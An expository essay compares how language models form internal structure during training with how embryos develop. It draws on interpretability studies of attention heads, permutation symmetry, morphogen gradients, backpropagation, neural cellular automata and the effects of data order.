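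The first component's large share of the variance means that all 16 heads respond to most tokens in nearly the same way. Baker and colleagues connect this component with finding where words begin and end, since its values are broadly positive for word endings and negative for word starts and spaces. But the method of measurement may also produce much of that share. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) measured susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights, then repeated the measurement with random noise in place of the samples that favour low loss. The first component's share rose from 71% to 87%, and the measurement became worse at telling the heads apart. The paper also removes this component before looking for groups of tokens, because it captures what the tokens have in common.

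The serpent was longest and thinnest at the earliest checkpoint, and its thinness reflects how alike the heads were at that point. A defender could liken the early serpent to an embryo's main axis, which also comes before the organs, but that axis makes the embryo's regions different.

The belly-to-back direction has better support. When Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately, the second component picked out the heads of the induction circuit in all four seeds. Earlier work had identified those heads by other methods, so the component could have failed to match them.

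### The spacing fin

The map also suggests that the model has some way of counting spaces, which nobody had noticed before. At step 9,000, a cluster of spacing tokens, such as spaces and newlines, had separated from the serpent's body. It later reattached and formed what Wang and colleagues call the "spacing fin". The tokens in the fin follow other spacing tokens, and the number of preceding ones tends to increase towards the fin's edge, where some tokens follow hundreds of spaces.

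UMAP can distort distances, so the fin could be an artefact. It is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, where its tokens sit in the middle of the serpent's head. Those components hold 98.39% of the variance, so whatever sets the fin apart must lie mostly in the remaining 1.6%. But the team redrew the map with neighbourhoods ranging from 15 points to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed any feature that did not appear every time. The average susceptibilities, which do not depend on the map, also change as the number of preceding spaces rises, so the heads do seem to respond differently after a long run of spaces.

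The fin is probably due in part to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The models' small vocabulary of 5,000 tokens leaves many spaces as separate tokens, so indented code contains long runs of them. Wang and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the small size of their models and the distortions of UMAP. The Pythia models instead have single tokens for runs of up to 24 spaces. Gordon and colleagues found that spacing tokens are still separate from other tokens in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but this is weaker evidence than finding a structure that counts spacing tokens would be.

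All four seeds formed a spacing fin, but not in the same way. The tokens first broke away from the body in seeds 1 and 2 but not in seeds 3 and 4. Wang and colleagues studied the other seeds less closely and do not know why the process differed. They also do not explain how the heads count. An obvious next experiment is to disable heads and see whether predictions after long runs of spaces get worse.

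### Why a head's number means nothing

The four models use different heads for the same jobs, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

| Seed | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

A mouse with its heart where its liver should be would be a very strange mouse. But swapping two heads in the same layer of a transformer makes no difference, because the layer adds their outputs together:

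$$\text{output} = x + \sum_{h=0}^{7} \text{head}_h(x)$$

Here *x* is the layer's input. Swapping all the weights of head 2 with those of head 6 changes only the order of the eight terms in the sum. The next layer receives only the total, so the model makes the same predictions. This property is called permutation symmetry.

Eight heads can go in 8! = 40,320 orders. With two layers, each model therefore has

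$$(8!)^2 = 1{,}625{,}702{,}400$$

equivalent arrangements, or about 1.6 billion. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads, such as GPT-2 small, has more than 10¹⁰⁴.

Training does not favour any of these arrangements. Every head in a layer starts with weights drawn from the same distribution and follows the same update rule, so each is equally likely to become an induction head. Seeds 1 and 3 both have an induction head at 1:6, but seed 1 has two induction heads out of eight, so seed 3's single induction head had a one in four chance of matching one of them.

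Swapping heads also leaves the serpent unchanged, because it reorders the 16 numbers for every token in the same way and so doesn't affect the distance between any two points. This helps when comparing seeds, since similar networks won't look different just because their heads are numbered differently. But it also means two networks can have matching maps without having their parts in matching places.

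Permutation symmetry only reorders heads, so it can explain why their index numbers differ between seeds but not why some seeds have more of them. Seeds 1 and 4 have two previous-token heads and two induction heads, while seeds 2 and 3 have one of each. The same job can evidently be split among different numbers of heads, unless seeds 2 and 3 have additional heads that were too weak for the earlier work to detect.

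The order of the layers does matter. In all four seeds, the previous-token heads are in the first layer and the induction heads are in the second, because an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head and information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. Depth is the closest thing these networks have to a shared body axis, but engineers build it in before training starts.

### What repeats in larger models

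Researchers have since compared larger models trained from different random seeds, which have more room to differ. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that parts of two models can correspond in several ways. They might do the same job, sit at a similar depth, appear at a similar time in training, connect to other parts in the same way, or occupy the same region of the space of possible weights. Anyone who claims that two networks share a structure should therefore specify which kind of correspondence they mean.

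Trott looked for previous-token heads in four Pythia models, ranging from 14 million to 410 million weights, with nine seeds of each. The heads appeared at around step 1,000 in all of the models, after roughly 2 billion tokens of text. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token. The heads' positions were less consistent, and in the smallest model they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Trott measured what the heads attend to and did not test whether the models' predictions rely on them.

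Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, made a broader comparison of 26 model designs. They trained 50 seeds of each design with two, four or eight layers, and five seeds of each version of GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. They matched each head in one network to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another network, then averaged the similarity scores over all the other seeds. A head can match any head in that layer, so permutation symmetry does not affect the result.

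In an eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least repeatable, especially in deeper models. The scores probably overstate the similarity, because the method keeps only the best match and because all heads agree on the first token of a prompt, which can attend only to itself. Longer prompts did give lower scores. Bali and colleagues also report that in later layers the less repeatable heads tended to matter more for the model's predictions, although the correlations were small and noisy.

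Depth was more consistent than the individual heads were. When the team let a head match any head in any layer, most of the best matches came from the same layer, although the best matches for middle-layer heads often came from neighbouring layers. In a map, heads from many designs grouped by relative depth, such as halfway through the network, instead of by layer number.

The networks were also more alike in their residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, than in their heads. Different heads can contribute different amounts and still produce a similar total, which would explain how networks with different heads make similar predictions. But Bali and colleagues measured similarity differently for the heads and the residual stream, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

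Weight decay made the heads more repeatable. When the team switched from the Adam optimizer to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, similarity between seeds rose in the deeper models and in every attention-only model, like those of Wang and colleagues. Prediction quality hardly changed. How closely networks resemble each other therefore depends partly on the training method, as well as on the architecture and data.

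Some groupings of tokens also persist across model sizes. Gordon and colleagues found 510 groups of tokens with similar susceptibilities in Pythia-14M. The same token can belong to different groups depending on its use, as when an asterisk means multiplication in one place and marks italics in another. In larger Pythia models, up to 100 times the size, members of these groups still tended to lie close together. The broad regions of the map also persisted, though they note that the "precise geometry varies".

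Across these studies, the networks' heads do the same set of jobs at roughly the same depths, and the networks distinguish types of token in broadly the same way. Which heads do each job, and sometimes how many, varies with the seed. This is substantial agreement for networks that start from different random weights, but it can be explained without a body plan.

All the networks within each comparison learned from the same kind of text. The four small models trained on part of the Pile, a large public collection of documents, and so did the Pythia models on the Pile as a whole. Any good model of that text has to tell opening quotation marks from closing ones and make use of repeated names. Birds and bats evolved wings independently, both for flight, and biologists call this convergence. Networks that solve the same prediction problem could become similar for much the same reason.

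Four seeds of one architecture are also a narrow sample, closer to a litter of mice than to a mix of mice and fish. A stronger test would train one architecture on very different data, such as music or protein sequences, and several architectures on the same text. If the common structure followed the data, that would favour convergence. *Patterning* (2026) proposes a method that relies on structure following the data. It uses susceptibilities in reverse, starting from a desired internal structure and working out which changes to the training data would produce it. The more widely this works, the less the structure resembles a vertebrate body plan, which embryos keep in almost any environment where they survive.

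## One global loss and many local cell signals

An embryo forms its body plan without any cell having access to the plan. In gradient-based training, by contrast, a program scores the whole network's output and uses that score to calculate how to change every weight.

### How position decides a cell's fate

A morphogen is a signalling substance whose local concentration tells a cell which fate to take. Suppose that cells at one end of a tissue release a morphogen, which then spreads by diffusion. According to Simsek and Özbudak (2022), in *Patterning principles of morphogen gradients*, the concentration falls in a straight line if only the far end of the tissue removes the morphogen. If the whole tissue removes it, the concentration falls exponentially:

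$$c(x) = c_0 \, e^{-x/\lambda}$$

Here *x* is the distance from the source, *c*₀ is the concentration at the source, and λ is the decay length, over which the concentration drops to about 37% of its value. Biologists call this change in concentration across space a gradient, but it is unrelated to the gradient of a loss.

In 1968 the biologist Lewis Wolpert proposed that cells switch fate at particular concentrations, and illustrated the idea with the three stripes of the French flag. Let *c*₀ be 1 and λ be 100 micrometres, and suppose that cells turn blue above a concentration of 0.5, white between 0.5 and 0.2, and red below 0.2. The boundaries are then at

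$$x = \lambda \ln\frac{c_0}{0.5} \approx 69 \text{ micrometres} \quad \text{and} \quad x = \lambda \ln\frac{c_0}{0.2} \approx 161 \text{ micrometres}$$

A cell 100 micrometres from the source is exposed to a concentration of 0.37 and turns white. Its colour doesn't depend on how long the tissue is or how many other cells have turned white. If the source doubled its output, both boundaries would move 69 micrometres further from it, and this mechanism wouldn't correct the shift.

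Real embryos do correct some such errors, also by local means. Bicoid, the first morphogen biologists identified, is a protein that spreads from the front end of the fruit fly embryo and activates a gene called *hunchback*. Jaeger and Martinez-Arias (2009), in *Getting the Measure of Positional Information*, point out that Bicoid varies between embryos about twice as much as *hunchback* activity does at its boundary. They favour the explanation that Bicoid also activates two genes that repress *hunchback*. An embryo with too much Bicoid therefore has more of the repressors, and the effects largely cancel. In embryos without the two repressor genes, the boundary varies as much as it would if it depended on Bicoid alone.

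Cells can also respond to how their own signal compares with their neighbours'. Lee, Hastings and colleagues (2022), in *‘Neighbourhood watch’ model*, tested this in chick embryos, where the relevant signals act across about 300 cell widths. They implanted beads soaked in activin, a protein that can start a primitive streak, the first visible sign of the body's midline. They put the beads where no streak normally forms and checked whether a gene that marks the streak was active.

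| Beads implanted | Embryos with an extra streak site |
|---|---|
| One activin bead between two plain beads | 6 of 14 |
| Three activin beads in a row | 2 of 9 |
| Activin beads with a plain bead separating them | 4 of 10 |
| Activin beads with a bead of inhibitor separating them | 6 of 12 |

If each cell responded only to its own dose, three activin beads should have worked at least as well as one, and adding an inhibitor should not have helped. A mathematical model in which cells respond to the difference between their own signal and the local average reproduced the pattern. Lee and colleagues found no settings for a fixed-threshold model that reproduced both the one-bead and three-bead results. The experiments used few embryos, but implanting signalling cells instead of beads gave similar results.

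A pattern can form even without a source at one end. Alan Turing, who coined the word "morphogen" in 1952, showed that chemicals reacting with each other as they diffuse can turn small random fluctuations into regular stripes or spots. The reaction and diffusion rates determine the spacing. The biologists Waddington and Deuchar initially thought this too "chancy" to explain something as regular as body segments, but others have since used it successfully to explain patterns such as those on fish and seashells.

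### How backpropagation works out each weight's change

Backpropagation is the algorithm that computes the gradient of the loss. A network with two weights in a row is enough to show how it works. The network multiplies its input *x* by *w*₁, then multiplies the result by *w*₂:

$$y = w_2 w_1 x, \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{2}(y - t)^2$$

Here *t* is the target, or correct output. Let *x* = 1, *w*₁ = 0.5, *w*₂ = 2 and *t* = 3. Backpropagation then takes three steps:

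1. Run the network forwards. The value between the two weights is 0.5 and the output is 1, so the error, *y* − *t*, is −2 and the loss is 2.
2. Multiply the error by the value that entered *w*₂. This gives −2 × 0.5 = −1, the gradient for *w*₂.
3. Pass the error back through *w*₂, which gives −2 × 2 = −4, then multiply by the value that entered *w*₁. That value is 1, so the gradient for *w*₁ is −4.

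Both gradients are negative, so both weights should increase. With a learning rate of 0.1, they become 0.9 and 2.1, the output rises to 1.89, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.62.

Changing only the target changes the gradient for both weights:

| | Target *t* = 3 | Target *t* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Error | −2 | 1 |
| Gradient for *w*₁ | −4 | 2 |
| Gradient for *w*₂ | −1 | 0.5 |

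With a target of 0, both weights should decrease, although the input and the network are exactly the same as before.

A network learns from many examples at once. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (Erden and Faltings, 2025) describes the gradient as the net influence of the whole dataset on each weight. When examples pull a weight in opposite directions, it can settle at a compromise that suits neither. Even a training step that uses only a small batch of examples starts from errors at the network's output.

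### What the messages contain

Anyone who claims that this contrast is fundamental has to show that cells respond only to local signals, that these signals contain no score for the whole embryo, and that a score for the whole network governs its weights.

Cells mostly respond to local signals, but a local signal can reflect the state of a whole tissue. Hormones travel through the entire body, and thyroid hormone triggers metamorphosis throughout a tadpole. In *Incorporating stochastic gene expression, signaling-mediated intercellular interactions, and regulated cell proliferation*, Barkan and Chou (2025) model a tissue in which specialised cells release a substance that mixes evenly. Its concentration is proportional to the number of specialised cells, so every stem cell in effect receives a count of them. When the number falls below 26, the concentration is low enough to trigger stem cells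 to produce more.

A defender of the comparison could fairly call a thermostat's set point a target in a weak sense. But the set point of 26 follows from the rates at which the cells make and respond to the substance, and it concerns only one quantity. An embryo has many such feedback loops, and nothing adds up their errors into a single number that determines each cell's next change.

Backpropagation also works by passing messages between neighbours. In the two-weight network, the update to *w*₁ uses only its own input and the value −4 passed back from the next layer, and doesn't use the target or the output directly. In this respect, a layer is about as isolated as a cell in a tissue, so training can't be called global on the grounds that every weight has direct access to the loss.

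The −4 is a derivative of the loss, so it gives the direction and rate at which a change at that point would alter the final error. A morphogen concentration of 0.37 contains no such information, and would be the same whether white cells at that position were useful or fatal to the embryo. An engineer can change every message in the network by changing *t* alone. An embryo has no equivalent of *t*, so a biologist who wants a different flag has to alter the source, the decay length or the thresholds.

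This limits what researchers can carry over from embryology. Wolpert's model predicts how far a boundary will move if the source doubles its output, because the cells follow fixed rules for responding to concentration. But if an engineer doubles the output of one part of a network during training, later updates will tend to compensate wherever the change has raised the loss.

### Natural selection as a global score

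Natural selection acts on whole organisms. An animal whose organs fit together badly tends to leave fewer offspring, however well each of its cells followed the local rules. Over many generations, these differences in reproduction shape the genome and therefore the local rules. So a defender of the comparison can argue that a global score also shapes development, only on a slower timescale.

Treating selection as an optimiser can lead to testable predictions. *Searching for physical principles of morphogenesis* describes work by Petkova and colleagues on the early fruit fly embryo, in which each cell contains noisy levels of four "gap gene" proteins. They assumed that cells use these levels to determine their position as accurately as is mathematically possible. From this they predicted how body segments would shift in mutants, and compared the predictions with stripes of gene activity in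 real embryos.

In *From the possible to the optimal*, Friedman, Tkačik and colleagues (2026) replaced selection with gradient descent. They simulated a row of 90 nuclei under exponential morphogen gradients. Every nucleus contained the same network of four genes and responded only to the concentrations at its own position, although gene products also diffused between neighbours. The researchers used a single loss to score the pattern across many simulated embryos, and gradient descent to adjust the 52 numbers that govern how the genes respond to the morphogens and to each other.

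One task was to divide embryos of slightly different lengths into four equal regions. This is hard because an exponential gradient doesn't stretch with the embryo. The boundary at 69 micrometres in the earlier example would be 13.8% of the way along a 500-micrometre embryo but 13.1% along one that is 5% longer. Friedman and colleagues obtained 107 networks that solved the problem with all four genes. The loss specified only the pattern, so the networks could produce it by different mechanisms. In some, the morphogens fixed the boundaries almost directly, and the pattern survived when the team removed the interactions between genes. Others relied on neighbouring regions repressing each other, and removing the interactions made their boundaries shift with embryo length.

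The networks' second task was to make position as easy as possible to infer from gene activity. They reached about 4.4 bits of information about position, enough to distinguish 21 equally likely regions, compared with 4.2 bits in real flies. When the team also required the pattern to scale with the embryo's length, 50 of the 67 successful networks had similar patterns, which resembled the sequence of gap genes in the fly. The resemblance is suggestive, but the team had built several features of the fly into the model, including the signs of some gene interactions. They call the view of evolution as optimisation "classical (but debated)" and say that their simulations don't show how real evolution behaves.

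Natural selection refutes the claim that biology has no global criterion, but it does less to support the comparison between training and embryos. Selection acts on differences in survival and reproduction, and an embryo gets no feedback about how it compares on these while it is still developing. Selection also provides no signed number showing which way a gene that contributed to an early death should have been different, and mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. So even if training resembles selection in having a global criterion, in this respect it is more like evolution than development.

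### Where the two landscapes come from

Waddington pictured a developing cell as a ball rolling down a hillside of branching valleys. Raju and Siggia (2023) point out in *A geometrical perspective on development* that he drew a complex network of genes controlling the hillside's shape from below. The genes determine how the cell changes, and the hillside is a way of drawing those changes, so the ball's downhill path doesn't imply that the cell is minimising something.

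A single gene shows how to build such a landscape. Let *z* be the gene's activity relative to a midpoint, and suppose that the chemistry of the cell makes it change at the rate

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3 + s$$

where *t* is now time and *s* is a signal from other cells. *Drawing a Waddington landscape to capture dynamic epigenetics* (2016) describes the landscape for one gene as the negative integral of this rate:

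$$V(z) = \frac{z^4}{4} - \frac{z^2}{2} - sz$$

Without a signal, the landscape has two valleys, at *z* = −1 and *z* = 1, representing two cell types. If *s* rises above about 0.385, the left valley disappears and every cell ends up in the right one. Signals from neighbouring cells therefore change the landscape, so a tissue of cells that signal to each other can't be described as balls rolling independently down one fixed slope. In training, the order is reversed, because engineers choose the loss first and the optimizer then uses it to determine how the weights move.

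With more than one gene, a simple landscape may not fully capture the dynamics. Gene activity can swirl as it approaches a stable state, and a ball rolling straight downhill would not follow such a path. Raju and Siggia explain that, by a theorem of the mathematician Stephen Smale, a landscape still works for a broad class of systems if it is given a metric, a rule that rescales distances from place to place. A cell then still moves downhill, but not by the steepest route. *Geometry of Gene Regulatory Dynamics* (Rand, Raju and colleagues, 2021) argues that this justifies Waddington's metaphor, and extends it to some systems of interacting cells, including Turing's. This is more like training than it first seems, since optimizers such as Adam also rescale the step for each weight and don't follow the steepest route.

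Barkan and Chou are less convinced. Biologists often estimate a landscape from data by assuming that cells spend most of their time in the deepest valleys. This works only if the dynamics don't swirl and the random noise is equally strong in every state. The noise in gene activity usually varies between states. A change of coordinates can remove either problem but not both. Otherwise, the estimated landscape can include false valleys or miss real ones. Barkan and Chou recommend working directly with the arrows that show how a cell in each state will change, which they call "Waddington's vector field".

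*Dynamic landscapes and statistical limits on growth during cell fate specification* (2024) provides the best case for a landscape with a target. It starts from a desired mix of cell types and derives the regulation that would produce that mix with the most growth. Under certain trade-offs between growth and control, a landscape that changes over time describes the result. This landscape does come from optimisation, but the theorist supplies the target. A cell that behaved this way would still be following its genes and signals, without access to the desired mix.

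### What a new gradient disturbs

Erden and Faltings trace a practical weakness in neural networks to this contrast. In *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025), they describe the random starting weights as a pool of variation and gradient descent as the selection that strengthens useful patterns within it. Once training has used up this pool, the network cannot produce new variation in just one place. The gradient from a new task points in a new direction, affects the entire network, and destroys what it had learned. Most researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, but Erden and Faltings prefer "destructive adaptation" because the new training actively overwrites the old knowledge.

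They argue that organisms can produce variation where it is needed. The developing nervous system makes too many connections and prunes the weaker ones. A developing limb starts with only the precursors of bone and of the skin's inner layer. Other tissues form around them in response to their signals, so a change to the skeleton doesn't require a matching change to every other tissue. In an experiment on fruit flies, altering the pathways that control eye development produced fairly complete eye-like structures on the wings.

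The two-weight network illustrates part of the argument. Suppose training has brought its output to 3, and an engineer then changes the target to 0. Both weights will change, and the new loss has no term for preserving the old output. But the weights need not change by the same amount. The gradient for *w*₁ was four times as large as the one for *w*₂, and the gradient for *w*₁ would have been zero if *w*₂ had been zero.

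A bigger problem for the argument is that forgetting depends on what the loss leaves out. As Erden and Faltings explain, a network can keep both skills if it trains on both tasks together, or if engineers mix old examples in with the new ones. The loss is just as global in those cases. They reply that storing old examples becomes impractical for a system that keeps learning throughout a long life, which may be true but is only a practical limit. Their contrast doesn't show that a global loss must destroy old knowledge, but it does identify something that embryos have and standard training lacks, which is a way to build a new part while leaving most of the others alone.

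### Using a global loss to train local rules

Some researchers combine the two processes by using gradient descent to find rules for simulated cells. In *Engineering morphogenesis of cell clusters with differentiable programming*, Deshpande, Mottes and colleagues (2025) simulated clusters of soft spheres that grow, divide, push against each other and release chemicals. Each cell contains a small gene network that responds to local conditions. They scored the whole cluster and used the gradient to adjust the strengths of the interactions between genes. Because cell division is partly random, they used a method that makes divisions that led to better scores more likely in future runs.

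In one experiment, a cluster of cells scored higher for stretching out horizontally. Cells at one end could not divide but released a chemical that the other cells could sense. In every run, gradient descent found a network in which the chemical suppressed division. Cells far from the source therefore divided most, pushing the tip to where there was even less of the chemical. Limb buds in animals also grow at the tip, but through a different local mechanism, in which the tip releases signals that promote growth.

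Another experiment started with 4 red cells and 16 blue ones and penalised the difference between the two counts. After 100 divisions, untrained clusters were just as unbalanced, while trained ones had nearly equal numbers of each type. In the trained networks, each type's chemical inhibits division in cells of that type and promotes it in cells of the other. The loss was calculated from counts over the whole tissue, but the growing cells never receive it and respond only to the chemicals around them.

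Neural cellular automata separate training from growth in a similar way. These are grids of cells that all update their states with the same small neural network, usually using only their own state and their neighbours'. In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) trained such a network to arrange 256 cells into a smiley face in 35 steps, starting from random states. The loss compared the whole final pattern with the target, and backpropagation carried the errors back through all 35 steps to the shared network. No cell received its position on the grid. Adding some long-range connections sped up learning. This makes sense, since a signal that moves one cell per step needs 15 steps to cross a grid 16 cells wide.

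A global loss can also shape the state from which growth begins. In *Learning Developmental Scaffoldings to Guide Self-Organisation*, Montero, Najarro and colleagues (2026) trained two networks together on a single error in the final image. One network supplied the local rule, and the other supplied a starting pattern, which the researchers compare to the chemical gradients that a mother leaves in an egg. The starting patterns were coarse sketches that made the target easier for the cells to reach, and using a more powerful pattern generator did not make them resemble the target much more closely.

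The starting patterns helped most when cells were unreliable. Montero and colleagues trained the system with each cell skipping a quarter of its updates, and it still worked well when cells skipped three quarters. An automaton without starting patterns quickly broke down in the same test, even though it had more steps to finish. Both systems did much worse with unreliable cells when they were trained without skipping, so the rule had to be trained with skipped updates as well as given a starting pattern.

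Other hybrids also use a global loss to train a local rule. *DiffeoMorph* (2025) trains a single rule that lets moving agents form three-dimensional shapes by signaling to each other. The review *A New Kind of Network?* (2026) reports that cellular automata can learn reaction-diffusion dynamics that produce Turing-like patterns. So gradient descent can find the kind of local mechanism that biologists have proposed for embryos.

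Training these automata is a separate process from their development. Sato, Masumori and Ikegami (2026), in *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation in the Developmental Dynamics*, trained 48 automata to grow into emojis by reducing the squared error between the final image and the target. They study development by examining what happens as a trained automaton runs. The automata in *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) needed 10,000 rounds of training, after which each could grow a lizard from one cell in about 50 steps. Gradient descent corresponds to evolution here because it improves a rule over many separate growths, while a single growth under that rule corresponds to the development of an embryo. In an ordinary network, the parts form during training, while error signals from the output are still changing the weights.

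## Who sets the order of experience

The error signals that shape a network's parts depend on which data the network gets and when, and engineers usually decide both. In an embryo or a young animal, what comes next depends much more on what has already developed.

### Embryos, young animals and training runs

In an embryo, one stage often produces the signal that starts the next. For example, a pouch grows out from the early brain to the outer layer of the head and signals the cells there to form the lens of an eye. The lens then signals the layer covering it to become the cornea. Biologists call this induction, a term unrelated to the induction circuits of language models. In some frogs, no lens forms if a surgeon removes the pouch early enough. If the pouch develops late, its signal also comes late, so the sequence needs no outside schedule.

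A young animal also produces some of its own experience. Before a newborn mouse opens its eyes, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across its retinas. The waves make neighbouring cells fire together, which helps the brain arrange its connections from the retina into an orderly map. Later, animals select what they see by moving. Babies look towards faces, and once they can hold a toy, they bring it close enough to fill much of their view.

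In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether this control matters. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, apart from a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other around in a small gondola, so both saw much the same things in the same order. Only the kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid an apparent drop, although the others recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. Seeing the same things in the same order was not enough without a link between the kitten's own movements and what it saw.

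In a standard training run, the order and timing of the data don't depend on which circuits the network has formed. A random number generator usually sets the order. Engineers sometimes divide a run into stages, such as general web text followed by a larger share of code, but they plan these stages around the data and the budget.

### Why the order of two updates matters

Each training step moves the weights, and the next step computes its gradient from the new position. Take a single weight *w* and two sources of data, A and B, with the losses

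$$L_A = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-a)^2, \qquad L_B = \tfrac{1}{2}(w-b)^2$$

A step on A moves the weight a fraction η of the way towards *a*, and a step on B moves it the same fraction of the way towards *b*. From a starting value *w*₀, the two orders give

$$w_{AB} = (1-\eta)^2 w_0 + \eta(1-\eta)a + \eta b$$

$$w_{BA} = (1-\eta)^2 w_0 + \eta(1-\eta)b + \eta a$$

and subtracting the second from the first leaves

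$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} = \eta^2(b-a)$$

With η = 0.1, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, the difference is 0.01. A weight that starts at 0 ends at 0.1 if A comes first and at 0.09 if B does.

The same reasoning works for a whole network. Let *g* be the gradient of each loss and *H* its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the change in the gradient as the weights move. After a step on A, the gradient for B is no longer *g*_B but roughly *g*_B − η*H*_B *g*_A. Adding up both steps in each order gives

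$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} \approx \eta^2\,(H_B\, g_A - H_A\, g_B)$$

In the one-weight example both Hessians equal 1, and this reduces to η²(*b* − *a*). The expression in brackets is called a Lie bracket. In *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, Kwapong (2026) found that the formula matched the measured gap in small image classifiers to within 1% for learning rates up to 0.01.

A difference of 0.01 hardly matters by itself. What happens over a long run depends on how the steps are arranged, as the one-weight example shows if it continues for 100 steps, half of them on each source:

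| Order of the 100 steps | Final weight |
|---|---|
| 50 on A, then 50 on B | 0.995 |
| 50 on B, then 50 on A | 0.005 |
| Alternating, ending on B | 0.526 |
| Alternating, ending on A | 0.474 |
| Shuffled at random | 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 |

Swapping A and B reverses the sign of the formula. In a shuffled run, A comes before B about as often as after it, so the small differences largely cancel. *The Order Is The Message* (LeDoux, 2026) compares their sum to a random walk, which grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the differences all pointed the same way, their sum would grow in proportion to the number of steps. *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning* (Dherin, 2023) notes that batches from the same mixture of data tend to have similar gradients, so each difference is probably small to begin with.

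Neither reason applies to long phases on a single source. With *k* steps in each phase, the gap in the one-weight example is

$$\left(1-(1-\eta)^k\right)^2 (b-a)$$

which approaches the full distance between *a* and *b*. The second phase erases nearly everything the first one did.

Dherin suggested that the bracket might be linked to catastrophic forgetting, and Kwapong tested this on pairs of tasks, such as telling apart two handwritten digits and then two others. The damage to the first task almost equalled the difference between the two training orders. Kwapong points out that this result is nearly guaranteed, because a network does well on the task it learned last.

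The formula describes single training steps, so it becomes less reliable over longer phases. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, used it to predict which of two datasets a language model should train on first to do better on a third. For instruction-following datasets, the predictions were right 98.1% of the time with one step on each dataset and 73.1% with 20 steps, compared with 50% for guessing.

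Repetition can remove the effect of order even without shuffling. Jung, Cho and Yun (2025) proved this in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Continual Linear Classification* for linear classifiers, which separate categories with a flat boundary. If one boundary can separate the categories in every task, a classifier that keeps cycling through the tasks ends up with the same boundary as one trained on all of them together.

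Repetition can also make order matter more. LeDoux trained networks on arithmetic modulo 9,973, in which numbers wrap round at 9,973 as hours do at 12. Every network trained on the same examples, 0.3% of the possible inputs. With two orders that stayed the same on every pass, networks reached 99.5% accuracy on new examples after 487 and 659 passes. One of these orders had been chosen at random. With reshuffling before each pass, accuracy was still 0.30% after 5,000 passes. This is an extreme result from one artificial task, but it means that shuffling can cancel something useful as well as noise.

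### The same text in a different order

Large language models mostly go through their text only once, so a fixed order does not repeat. Researchers can still sort the text from easy to hard, which is called a curriculum. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, trained seven models with 500 million weights each on the same 10 billion tokens. They shuffled the text for one model and sorted it by a different measure of difficulty for each of the others. Five of the six models trained on sorted text were ahead of the shuffled one for roughly the first 4 billion tokens, but the gap then narrowed. The model whose text went from limited to varied vocabulary peaked 1.8% above the shuffled one. With only one model per order, chance could explain a difference that small.

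In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion weights for up to 300 billion tokens. They cut the text into fixed pieces and sorted them by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency or by verb variety. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one type of question grammar by about 9 percentage points on average, but not in the model with 410 million weights. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points.

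When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb order, much of its advantage disappeared, so the direction mattered. But sorting also changed when each kind of text appeared; the frequency order, for instance, put a lot of computer code early. The experiment therefore shows that order had an effect, but not that going from easy to hard caused it. The smaller models also became less stable late in training when their text was shuffled, but this difference had mostly disappeared in models with 410 million weights.

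In *midtraining*, engineers add specialised data, such as code, before the final tuning of a model. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) varied the start of this phase from 12 billion to 105 billion tokens into the run, and the share of specialised data from 10% to 80%. High shares worked well when the phase started early but did harm when it started late. But changing the start or the share also changes how much specialised data a model gets, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of order.

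Defenders of the comparison can reply that a network may develop in a regular order whatever the order of its data. Elgaar and Amiri fitted a statistical model with five phases to measurements of their smallest networks. The networks went through the same sequence of phases under every data order, and the main difference was how long each phase lasted. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models trained on thoroughly mixed text learn to predict books, papers and web pages first, then mathematics, then code and explicit reasoning.

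This likeness is real because what a network has already learned affects what it can learn from the next batch. An induction head, for example, is of little use until a previous-token head exists. But in an embryo, the earlier stage also produces the next signal, while in a standard training run, earlier learning changes only how the network responds to data that would have arrived anyway. Some of the regular order also has a simpler explanation, since common tokens tend to come before rare ones.

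### Training vision networks like infants

Newborns see blurred, low-contrast images with little colour. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained a network on images that were similarly degraded at first and gradually improved, on a schedule based on human vision from birth to age 25. They tested the network on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. An ordinary network classified them by shape 34% of the time. The network trained with the strongest version of the schedule did so 90% of the time, compared with about 96% for adults.

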